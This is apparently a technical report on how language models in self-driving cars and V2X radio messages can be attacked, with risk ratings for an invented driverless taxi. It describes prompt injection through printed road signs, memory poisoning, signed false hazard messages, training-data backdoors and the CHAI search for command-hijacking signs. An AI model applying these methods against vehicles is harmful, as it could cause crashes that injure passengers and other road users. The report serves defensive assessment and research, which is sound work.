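# Security risks of language models in self-driving decisions: hostile inputs, attacks on vehicle radio links, and crashes

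## How language models and radio messages enter driving decisions

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Since about 2023, developers have been adding language models to that software. These are neural networks trained on text that produce text or other output step by step. A vision-language model also takes in images, and a vision-language-action model additionally outputs movements, which in a car means a planned path. Some cars also have a radio for V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), the exchange of messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices or networks.

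Engineers want language models and radio messages in self-driving cars for the information they add. A language model can help a car interpret a police officer's hand signals, and a radio message can report a vehicle hidden behind a building. But attackers can use the same channels. Words on a sign can reach the language model, and a V2X receiver accepts messages from unknown senders about things the car's own sensors cannot check. The damage a hostile input can do depends a good deal on where it enters the driving software.

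### One driving cycle

The software in an automated car repeats a cycle, usually ten to fifty times a second. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h towards a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb.

1. **Sense.** Cameras, radar and, in some cars, lidar (ranging by laser) record the surroundings. Other sensors measure the car's own motion.
2. **Interpret.** Software turns the raw data into a description: a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, a green light, a parked van.
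3. **Predict.** It estimates what the others will do next, including the chance that the pedestrian steps out.
4. **Plan.** It computes a path, meaning a series of positions with a time attached to each.
5. **Control.** It converts the start of that path into steering, braking and motor commands.

The cycle then repeats with new data, and a new path replaces the old one before the car has finished driving it. A planner that plans six seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second uses only the first tenth of a second of each plan. A single bad plan between two good ones may therefore barely change the car's motion, but several bad plans in a row could change it much more.

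Many recent systems merge the five steps. An "end-to-end" network turns camera images directly into a path, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, trains its model end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road layouts inside it, partly so that other software can check them, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

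A language model's speed largely determines what it can do in driving decisions. Guo and Su (2026) estimate in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* that one control cycle allows roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one run of a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.3 to 1.4 metres during the control cycle and 7 to 28 metres during the model run.

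### Where the language model sits

One answer to the speed problem is to pair a fast planner with a slower language model that gives guidance. Waymo's model works this way. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets camera images. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the vision-language model's output semantic "hints". A decoder combines these hints with the fast component's output to produce predictions and a path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lanes may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone.

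An advisory model does not have to run all the time. Guo and Su describe DualDriveVLA, a research system that calls its vision-language model in only about 15% of scenarios and runs 1.9 times as fast as a version with the model always on. It scored 91.00 on the NAVSIM v1 driving benchmark, against 92.10 for a variant that ran both parts of the system on every frame. Such designs give attackers another possible target, the trigger that determines when the model is called. If the model is not synchronized with the control cycle, its advice can also be out of date by the time it arrives.

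The second way to use a language model is as the planner itself, and the best-documented case is Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models with downloadable weights. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page updated in August 2026, describes how the models work. Encoders process video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and an optional text prompt, and pass the results to a language-model backbone. The backbone generates a written explanation of the manoeuvre. A separate network then uses the backbone's internal state to generate a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering the next 6.4 seconds. This network works in accelerations and curvatures, so a car could physically follow the path, but the path may not be safe.

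The explanation and the path are therefore separate outputs, and they can disagree. NVIDIA reports that further training of the first Alpamayo model made them 37% more consistent, so they were not fully consistent before. A reviewer still has to check the path even when the logged explanation is sensible. NVIDIA also reports city road tests of that model at 99 milliseconds per run, right at the limit of the control budget, so the figure of 500 to 2,000 milliseconds is not a fixed limit.

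A third group of designs puts the language model outside the car. *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys these research systems. In one of them, EC-Drive, a small model in the vehicle handles normal conditions. When it detects an anomaly or its confidence is low, it sends the case to a language model on a cloud server and updates the driving plan with the answer. In other systems, a central model coordinates a group of vehicles, or the vehicles' models exchange messages about their intentions before each one acts. Driving decisions in these designs therefore depend partly on the network link. Researchers did much of this work in simulation because, as Wu and colleagues note, vehicles are expensive and the rules for public roads are strict.

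Developers can also use a language model in training and leave it out of the car. In a process called distillation, they train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Guo and Su cite Orion-Lite, a vision-only student with 0.1 billion parameters that outscored its 7-billion-parameter teacher on the Bench2Drive benchmark. A student like this has no language model to receive a written instruction, but it may still reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

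### What is on the road in December 2026

The makers' announcements mix two kinds of product. In driver assistance, which the engineering body SAE International classes as Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises continuously and remains responsible. In a driverless service, classed as Level 4, the car drives without human supervision inside a defined area and set of conditions. A security assessor has to treat the two differently because a human who is paying attention can correct a wrong path at Level 2, while only other software can do so at Level 4.

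Waymo's taxis are the clear example of Level 4 automation, having driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo's full foundation model is too large to run in a vehicle, so the company distils it into smaller onboard models that mirror its structure. A separate layer checks proposed paths. Waymo has not disclosed how much of the vision-language model's behaviour the onboard version retains, or how often it alters a path.

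NVIDIA's published Alpamayo models range from 10 to 34 billion parameters. The company describes them as teacher models that run in data centres, from which carmakers can distil student models for its in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. In October 2026 it added Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model meant for vehicles, which Briski (2026) lists among the company's new releases in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, discusses the problem Edge addresses. Edge still pairs causal reasoning with a generated path, according to *英伟达博客发声*, a report in the Chinese trade publication Leiphone. These sources don't establish that a customer's car is running Edge.

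The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the car people most often connect with Alpamayo. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a Mercedes "with Alpamayo" would be on the road in the first quarter, as reported in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). In August, however, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, and it counted Mercedes as a partner for its wider DRIVE products, not for Alpamayo. NVIDIA describes the CLA's software as an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel, and does not mention Alpamayo.

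The hardware is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco recalls trying a Mercedes in California in spring 2026. That car used NVIDIA's older Orin computer, whereas NVIDIA names Thor as the target for Alpamayo student models. So the CLA has a learned planner, and it may contain a component descended from a language model, but this is undocumented. An attack that works on the downloadable Alpamayo weights is a reason to test the CLA, but it does not show that the CLA is vulnerable.

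The Mercedes product is Level 2. Its city-driving version, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights while the driver supervises. Reports differ on where it is available. La Rocco wrote in October that it had started in China and North America, with early access in Stuttgart and Munich due at the end of the year. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, wrote in mid-November that customers in California would get it "late this year". Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a separate plan with NVIDIA and Uber for a Level 4 taxi based on the S-Class.

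In China, XPENG has gone furthest in putting a vision-language-action model into ordinary customers' cars. It began the full rollout of its second-generation model on September 22, 2026. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the model retains 30 seconds of road data and predicts surrounding traffic up to six seconds ahead, and that a distilled "Lite" version runs on weaker computers. In late November XPENG announced a way to run the model on older Orin-X chips. This was difficult because a conventional vision-language model with billions of parameters needs several seconds per run on such a chip, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026). In a company release, XPENG's chairman talks of full autonomy within one to three years, but the release also states that the system "remains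 a supervised intelligent driving system" (XPENG, 2026). The company's robotaxi had begun road tests by March.

XPENG also says that the new design drops the language step. Earlier vision-language-action models translated the scene into words and derived the action from them. The new model goes from images to action through internal codes. CarSifu's *Xpeng unveils new tech for AI, robotaxis, humanoid robots, flying cars* calls this route "Vision-Implicit Token-Action". Dropping the language step saves time and removes a written intermediate result that an attacker could try to steer, but that an investigator could also have read after a crash.

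A car whose driving model has no language step still uses language. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that the unified model combines visual, linguistic and motion data. The September update added a voice command for leaving a parking space, and XPENG's account of its robotaxi in 2025 had vision-language models working alongside the new model. The model's internal codes also give no protection against a misleading image. An assessor should take "no language step" to describe only the middle of the model and should keep testing its inputs.

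### What V2X adds

Cars mostly use V2X radios to broadcast short messages to any receiver in range, without setting up a connection first. How the messages are used depends on the receiver. The main message types have different names in Europe and the United States but serve similar purposes.

| Message | Sender | Content | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety message (US); cooperative awareness message (Europe) | Vehicles | Position, speed, heading, size | About 10 a second in the US; 1 to 10 in Europe, depending on movement |
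| Hazard notification | Vehicles, roadside units | An event such as a breakdown or roadworks | When the event occurs, then repeated |
| Signal phase and timing, with a map message | Roadside units at junctions | State of the lights, time to the next change, lane layout | Up to 10 a second for the signal, about 1 for the map |
| Collective perception (Europe); sensor data sharing (US) | Vehicles, roadside units | Objects that the sender's sensors have detected | Up to about 10 a second |
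| Pedestrian and cyclist messages | Phones or worn devices | Position and movement | Varies |

Direct radio typically reaches a few hundred metres, more with a clear line of sight and less between tall buildings. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 300 metres in about 22 seconds. Two incompatible technologies share the frequencies around 5.9 GHz, one derived from Wi-Fi and one from mobile telephony. A car can also exchange data through the mobile network, which extends the range to anywhere with coverage but adds delay and relies on a server.

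Digital signatures let a receiver check where a direct message came from. Each vehicle holds secret keys and, for each key, a certificate from an authority that other vehicles trust. The vehicle computes a signature from each message and a secret key. The receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key in the certificate, and checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority. If even one bit of the message has changed on the way, verification fails. Vehicles change certificates frequently so that nobody can use signatures to track one car across a city. The messages normally travel unencrypted, since everyone nearby needs to read them. A valid signature shows that an enrolled device sent exactly this message, but it does not show that the message is true.

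Most cars on the road have no V2X radio. In 2017 the US road-safety regulator proposed requiring one in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the Wi-Fi type in large numbers of cars since the eighth-generation Golf, and in China several makers offer the cellular type on some models. In these cars, the messages mainly trigger warnings for the driver.

No maker discussed above documents a production car in which V2X messages reach a language model. NVIDIA lists camera video, text and the car's own motion as Alpamayo's inputs. A Waymo slide for the MLSys conference lists camera, lidar, radar, text prompts and vehicle history. These short lists are weak evidence that radio data is absent, because it could arrive indirectly. For instance, a navigation system could turn traffic reports into route guidance, which the later Alpamayo models accept as text.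 Still, for now, attacks that reach a language model through V2X apply to research systems and possible future designs.

### How the tests keep score

Most studies of hostile inputs report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the study's own definition of success. Success may mean a wrong description of a traffic light in one study, a path that shifts by some distance in another, and a collision in a third, so two studies that both report a rate of 80% may have measured very different outcomes.

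Whether the model's output affects what happens next in the test is just as important. An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the next image is the same whatever the model produces. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the output moves the car and changes the view, and errors can build up or disappear.

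NVIDIA's figures show that open-loop error and closed-loop scores are only loosely connected. Its open-loop error is the average distance, in metres, between the recorded driver's path and the closest of six candidate paths from the model. A car has to commit to one path without knowing which of the six is best. From Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, this error fell by a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.916 metres, while the closed-loop score nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37. From 1.5 to the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, the open-loop error barely changed, at 0.911 metres, and the closed-loop score rose to 1.50, with overlapping margins of error. Larger models don't always do better in the closed loop either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model of 68 million parameters, roughly 150 times smaller than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, that finished ahead of both in NVIDIA's simulator.

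Many closed-loop studies report a driving score, which combines progress with penalties. In the long-used form from the CARLA simulator, the score for one route is

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty × penalty × …

with one factor below 1 for each collision or violation. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.60. A car that completes 90% of its route and hits one vehicle gets 90 × 0.60 = 54. A car that stops for good after 54% of the route, having touched nothing, also gets 54. When an attack halves a driving score, the reader still needs the collision count.

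An attack can have a high success rate without causing a crash, as an invented example shows. A tester shows a planner 100 recorded images of a red light, each with some hostile alteration, and counts a success whenever the planner outputs "accelerate". It does so 90 times, so the attack success rate is 90%. The tester then runs the attack in a closed loop. The car approaches the light at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with 30 metres to the stop line. The alteration works only from a narrow range of angles, so the wrong output lasts 0.3 seconds, during which the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. The car is then travelling at 10.3 metres per second with 27 metres left. To stop at the line, it must brake at 2.0 metres per second squared instead of the 1.7 needed without the attack, a difference a passenger would hardly notice.

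If the same wrong output lasts two seconds, the car reaches 12 metres per second with 8 metres left. Stopping at the line then requires braking at 9 metres per second squared, about the most that good tyres allow on dry asphalt. On a wet road, the car slides into the junction. The open-loop success rate is 90% in both cases.

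## Mapping who can reach the model and what its output can move

An assessment has to begin with a specific car, because the same misleading sign could send one car through a red light but only change a caption on the passenger's screen in another. The assessor lists everyone who can supply input to the language model, then works out what the model's output can affect.

### The example car

The worked examples from here on use an invented driverless taxi, called the example car. It drives in a city at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). It operates at Level 4, so nobody on board is ready to take over. It has cameras and radar but no lidar. A vision-language-action model receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and ten times a second it proposes a path for the next six seconds. A motion controller turns the path into steering, motor and brake commands. Ordinary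 software writes the text prompt from the passenger's requests, route guidance, radio messages, notes from earlier trips and replies from the operator's servers.

A separate emergency brake has its own computer and uses only the radar. When an object in the car's path is too close, it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. It can't steer or release the brakes, and it has no information about traffic lights. The car also has a V2X receiver, which checks signatures, and a mobile-data link to the operator.

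The S-Class taxi that NVIDIA and Uber plan is fairly close to this design, with end-to-end AI and classical driving software running in parallel, according to Soares. The design is pessimistic in including V2X messages in the text prompt, which research systems do but no documented production car does.

### Who can write to the model

| Channel | Who can write to it | From what distance | What the output can move |
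|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Anyone who can place a sign, sticker or screen near the road | Line of sight to the car; the attacker may have left | Path: steering and speed |
| Passenger speech | Passengers, or a loudspeaker in the cabin | Inside the car | Destination and stops; the path, through the prompt |
| Navigation text | Map suppliers, people who report traffic or name places | Anywhere with internet access | Route and lane; the path, through the prompt |
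| Other vehicles' messages | Anyone who controls an enrolled device | A few hundred metres | Speed and lane, including hard braking |
| Roadside notices | Road authorities, contractors, intruders in their systems | A few hundred metres from the unit; anywhere through its server | Speed, lane and route of every equipped car that passes |
| Memory | Earlier passengers and any source the car saves notes from | Earlier trips | Whatever the saved note influences, trip after trip |
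| Training data | Data suppliers, labellers, publishers of model weights | Anywhere, months in advance | Every output, across the fleet |
| Server replies | The operator's staff, cloud suppliers, intruders | Anywhere | Route and prompt; with an update, the model itself |

An attacker's distance from the car, in space or time, is a poor guide to the danger. The person who put up a sign may be at home when the taxi passes it, and training data may have been altered a year earlier. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoors among the threats to planning models. A backdoor is a hidden rule from training that stays inactive until a trigger appears. A backdoor in the example car's model would affect the whole fleet, while a passenger's words affect one car.

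Radio messages consist mostly of numbers, so it is less obvious how they could carry instructions to a language model. In *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Dewangan and Msahli (2026) identify where text comes in, including text fields in hazard notifications, roadside advisories and companion apps. The attackers they consider include an insider with valid credentials, whose messages pass every signature check.

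Attacks through an assistant's memory are easy to overlook because the attacker and the victim never need to be in the car together. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker inserts false preferences into the assistant's long-term memory. The planner then pursues the wrong goal, and a safety check approves the plan because each manoeuvre is physically safe.

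Their proposed design limits the damage by dividing authority. One agent talks to the passenger and may pass on goals, but not manoeuvres. A second agent proposes manoeuvres but can't command the brakes, and a fixed set of rules approves the proposal, sends it back or substitutes a cautious alternative. The example car lacks this division because all its text sources feed into one prompt. An assessor should assume that anyone who can write to one of those sources can influence the car's path, until a test shows otherwise.

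The threat list in UN Regulation 155, the vehicle cybersecurity regulation available on EUR-Lex, is a useful check for gaps. It covers dishonest staff at server operators, forged V2X messages, Sybil attacks (one attacker posing as several vehicles), tampered updates and manipulated sensor data. It doesn't cover words in the camera's view or text in a model's prompt, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk". For malicious V2X messages, it lists verifying authenticity and integrity as the remedy, but a false message with a valid signature passes that check. The UK proposed amendments on operator risks in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), so the list may change.

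### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

The automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 provides a procedure for turning such a map into risk ratings. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure's terms using the standard's own example, a headlamp. The table shows the headlamp example beside two attacks on the example car.

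| Step | Headlamp | Printed sign | Signed false hazard message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset: what needs protecting | The signal that switches the lamp | The model's proposed path | The model's proposed path |
| Damage scenario: harm to road users | The lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree | The taxi runs a red light and crossing traffic hits its side | The taxi brakes hard for nothing and the car behind hits it |
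| Threat scenario: the breach behind it | A forged "off" signal | The model treats the sign's text as an instruction | The model believes in an obstacle that isn't there |
| Attack path: the steps | Bluetooth, navigation computer, gateway, lamp | Sign, camera, model, path, motors | Enrolled device, receiver, prompt, model, path, brakes |
| Impact rating | Severe | Severe | Major |
| Feasibility rating | Medium | Medium, later high | Medium, later high |
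| Risk value | 4 | 4, later 5 | 3, later 4 |

The impact rating has four levels and can cover safety, money, operation and privacy. It depends on the consequence and not on how clever the attack is. Feasibility describes how easy the attack path is. The assessor then looks up the risk value, from 1 to 5, in a matrix. Marques and colleagues reproduce the standard's example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
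|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sign's impact is severe because a side-on collision at city speed can kill. The emergency brake offers little protection because it reacts to objects in front of the taxi and has no information about the red light. The false message's impact is major because a rear-end collision at these speeds is more likely to injure than to kill. The emergency brake cannot help in this case because it can only add braking. If the same message could make the taxi swerve into oncoming traffic, its impact would also be severe.

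The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility but gives three examples, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares. The most detailed adds up points for the effort an attacker needs, so a high total means low feasibility. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points below are estimates for the example car, first for the person who develops the attack and then for a follower who copies it.

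| Factor | Sign, first attacker | Sign, follower | Message, first attacker | Message, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (up to a day) | 4 (up to a month) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Inside knowledge | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
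| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialized) | 4 (specialized) |
| Total | 14, medium | 1, high | 15, medium | 9, high |

Anyone can print a sign and display it on a street, but the first person to attempt the sign attack has to find text that works on this model. Knowing which published model the taxi's software is based on makes that easier. Once a working sign is public, others can copy it without any skill.

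To send the false message, the attacker needs an enrolled device that will sign it. The points for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment match Breier and Hou's reference values for defeating an authorization check on a vehicle computer. The extra point is for having to be within radio range. Message formats are public, so inside knowledge adds no points.

Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for the follower, who repeats a known method, because vehicles stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a sign, which anyone can photograph. On that basis, the risk values are 5 for the sign and 4 for the message.

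A tamper-resistant chip that protects the signing key justifies a lower feasibility rating for the message only if there is no easier route to the same result. Breier and Hou use the term "dominance" for cases where a simple path makes a difficult one with the same consequences irrelevant. An attacker who can feed false sensor data to an intact V2X unit may get it to sign a false message without ever extracting the key. The assessor has to address that path before lowering the rating because of the chip.

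The choice of rating method can matter more than any of these details. The simplest method in the standard rates feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the target, with network access rated high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. A printed sign fits none of these well, because the attacker neither touches the car nor connects to it. An analyst who classifies it as "physical" gets a risk value of 2 instead of 5. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a proximity scale from another method, HEAVENS, that runs the opposite way, with "high" for physical attacks and "low" for remote ones. An assessor should therefore record the method and the reason for each factor along with the rating.

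The impact scale also needs adapting for channels where attacks mostly cause inconvenience. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which applies the standard's method to language-model assistants, grades operational harm by how hard it is to undo. That would suit the passenger-speech channel, where a wrong destination is easy to correct.

### Putting a number on the risk

Ratings such as "medium" are coarse, and they leave out whether the car would notice the attack. Dewangan and Msahli propose a formula that includes this:

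R = p × I × (1 − D)

Here p is the probability that the attack occurs, I is its impact, and D is the share of such attacks that the defences detect or stop. All three range from 0 to 1, so R does too.

Take a hazard message whose text field contains an instruction to the model. Set the impact at 0.7. For D, Dewangan and Msahli's August 2026 tests on simulated messages offer a measured figure: their filter, a classifier with 110 million parameters, missed 2.0% of hostile inputs, so D is 0.98. The probability is a guess, say 0.1. Then

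R = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0014

If the operator accepts any R up to 0.001, the taxi fails. If the assessor guesses that p is 0.05 instead, R is 0.0007 and the taxi passes. With a guess of 0.001, R falls to 0.000014, a hundredth of its first value. The car is the same in each case, and nobody has data to show which guess is right. Dewangan and Msahli suggest estimating p from the frequency of attacks in simulation logs, but whoever runs the simulation decides that frequency. Attackers also respond to defences, so p may rise on the channels where D is low.

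D depends on how well the filter matches the attack. The filter learned to recognise manipulative text, so it may miss a plain lie, such as a false report of a stopped vehicle round the corner, which contains no such text. If D is 0 for that message, R is 0.07, fifty times higher, with p and I unchanged.

The formula for the whole system averages the weighted risks of all listed threats, so adding ten harmless threats to a list of ten halves the result. The example in ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this dilution by using the most feasible path to each threat scenario.

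A related proposal keeps feasibility but drops the guessed probability. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates attacks on a lane-keeping system from inside the car's internal network. Random false values and a shaped false signal both received the maximum risk value of 5. Yet the best detector flagged 99.9% of the random values, while no detector flagged more than 2.4% of the shaped signal. The paper therefore multiplies impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that goes undetected, then adds 1. This gives the shaped signal a score of 4.91 and the random values a score of 1.01.

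This separates the two attacks well, but it treats detecting an attack as equivalent to preventing harm. In the same simulation, blocking the position signal pushed the car 1.02 metres off course, beyond the 0.9-metre half-width of its lane. A monitor detected the attack at once, so the attack got the lowest possible score, 1.00. An assessor who uses either formula should count an attack as detected only if the alarm comes early enough and something in the car acts on it. R is then useful for comparing defences against one attack, with p held constant, but it is a poor basis for declaring a car safe.

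### What AI-assisted hacking does to the ratings

Feasibility points measure human effort, and AI tools reduce that effort. *GARAGE* (2026) tested eight language models on four real automotive attacks, with all direct knowledge of the attack removed from the material they received. The proprietary models still reconstructed valid attack paths, averaging 59.0 out of 100 on the study's measure. They did much worse on the practical steps, covering 15.0% of those for executing the attack. Newer models have since replaced tested ones such as Gemini 3.0 Flash, so an assessor shouldn't treat 15% as a ceiling.

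AI assistance can change a rating abruptly because the points for time are uneven. Work of up to six months gets 17 points, but work of up to one month gets only 4. Breier and Hou give 27 points, or very low feasibility, to the first attacker who uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a computer's start-up check. If AI assistance brought that work under a month, the total would fall to 14, or medium feasibility. AI might also let a proficient attacker manage without an expert, which would lower the total to 11, or high feasibility.

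Inside knowledge can lose its value in the same way. Ud din and Ahmed compared an attacker who had confidential design data with one who learned the car's behaviour from recorded network traffic. The two caused almost the same displacement, but using recorded traffic cut the required effort from 21 points to 8 and raised feasibility from low to high. Their method used standard statistics, which a language model can readily explain and program.

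AI has less effect on the window of opportunity and the equipment, because somebody still has to put up the sign or bring a radio within range. For the example car, a sensible precaution is to calculate each rating again with the points for time and expertise one level lower. The first attacker's totals then fall to 8 for the sign and 9 for the message, which makes both paths highly feasible even before anyone publishes a method.

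### Is the model in the safety-critical loop?

All these ratings assume that the model's output can cause a crash, but researchers disagree about whether it can. Dewangan and Msahli write that language models in V2X systems are "not part of safety-critical control loops", meaning the cycles of sensing, deciding and acting whose failure can hurt someone directly. *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-prediction language model as "embedded in the control loop".

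Much of this disagreement comes from studying different systems. Dewangan and Msahli studied models that summarize messages and assist operators, mostly at the roadside or on servers, and they excluded direct control of vehicles. Yang and colleagues discuss a predictor whose output the driving software uses. They too prefer that the language model advise while a conventional, verifiable controller drives.

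In Waymo's system, a vision-language model that only advises can still affect how the car drives. Its hints feed the decoder that produces the car's path, so even a slow hint can change that path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* goes further, interpreting Waymo's account to mean that a foundation model trained end to end controls the company's commercial cars.

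Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that even the best models still hallucinate (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The company's separate checking layer holds each path to physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so an assessor would need to know which inputs it shares with the model it checks.

For a given car, the assessor can settle the matter by following the model's output to the brakes:

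1. List every output of the model, including hints and internal codes, and every component that receives it.
2. In a simulator or on a test bench, hold all other inputs constant and replace the output with a different one, a late one and none at all.
3. Record whether the steering, motor or brake commands change, by how much and how soon.
4. Repeat the runs with the independent safety layer switched on, and note which changes it stops and which sensors it needs to do so.

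If no replacement ever changes a command, the model is outside the loop. If commands change only within limits that another component enforces, the model is inside the loop with bounded influence, and the assessor has to test those limits. In the example car, the model is inside the loop because the proposed path goes straight to the motion controller. The emergency brake limits collisions with objects the radar can detect ahead, but it doesn't stop needless braking or a turn into the wrong lane.

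The run with no output is easy to skip, particularly when the model only advises. If a taxi depends on its language model to recognise a police officer's signal to stop, an attacker may only need to keep the model from responding.

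## Testing with misleading text in the camera's view

The printed sign got the highest risk value of the attacks rated on the example car. This rating assumed that the model would act on the sign's words. In published tests of that assumption, how often models followed text in a scene ranged from almost never to more than 90% of the time for one model.

### Why a model that reads signs may obey a poster

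A vision-language model converts a camera image into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format as the tokens that stand for pieces of text. It joins the two into one sequence and calculates each next piece of output from all of it:

P(next token | text tokens so far, visual tokens)

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, trace the weakness to this design. The training objective is the same whether or not the sequence includes an image, which blurs the boundary between image and text tokens. Words in a picture can then match the words of the prompt so closely that they outweigh everything else in the picture.

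*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that the attack worked more often when the picture of a text was closer to the text itself in the shared representation of images and text. Correlations between distance and success ranged from -0.71 to -0.93.

The sequence also doesn't record who wrote the words. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, contrast this with text-only systems, where a developer can at least keep the operator's instructions separate from outside documents. A road-closed notice and an advertisement both reach the model as pixels in one image. A car can't ignore all text in the scene, because a genuine notice sometimes has to override the planned route.

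### Misreadings and commands

Text in the camera's view can affect a model in two ways. The model may treat the text as evidence and mistake a lettered van for an ambulance, or it may identify the van correctly but follow the lettering as an instruction. Research on the first problem is older. *QuISE* (2026) traces it to 2021, when researchers found that a misleading label could override what a picture showed in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading labels cut accuracy by 26% on average in a benchmark of 99 vision-language models.

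A tester needs to check for both misreadings and the influence of commands, because they show up in different outputs. Questions about the scene will expose a misreading, but a model influenced by a command may describe every pedestrian correctly and still output a decision to drive on. Scene text can also do harm by delaying an answer without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that some text triggers overlong reasoning in a robot's model, which is a problem for the example car because it needs a new path every tenth of a second.

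### Early tests on driving questions

Chung and colleagues were among the first to test misleading text on driving scenes. They had a language model write false answers to questions about traffic scenes, added those answers to the images, and put the questions to four open models of the time (LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp). On 1,000 questions about real traffic, 32 to 52% of the models' answers matched those they gave without the attack. On a counting task with simulated images, 17 to 35% matched, and this fell to between 1 and 4% when one image contained false answers to several questions.

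These results come from models answering questions about still images, with no vehicle involved. Chung and colleagues call their physical examples "toy experiments with semi-realistic attacks" and warn that real traffic could make the results much less consistent.

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds misleading text that looks as if it belongs in the scene. A language model is given an image, a question and the correct answer. It picks a false answer and a believable surface for the text, and an image generator then paints the words in. On driving questions, GPT-4o gave wrong answers 73.4% of the time under this attack and 47.1% of the time without it, a difference of 26 percentage points. For LLaVA, the figures were 80.0% and 65.6%. In four cases, the team also printed the text and photographed it in real surroundings.

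### CHAI

The most thorough test of signs as commands is *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), presented at the SaTML security conference in 2026. The attacker can show a sign or screen to the vehicle's cameras but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker knows the task and the model's standing prompt, and can query the same model beforehand but sees only its outputs. Full access to one model's internals didn't significantly improve the attack, so a carmaker can't rely on secret weights for protection.

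Cao and colleagues design a new text for every image. CHAI looks for one sign that works across many images, and it chooses the sign's wording and appearance together. Each candidate gets a score:

score = number of training images in which the model outputs the attacker's chosen action

In the first stage, a language model generates short phrases and uses the failures to generate better ones. A search program then tries combinations of phrase and appearance, keeps those with the highest scores and tries similar ones next.

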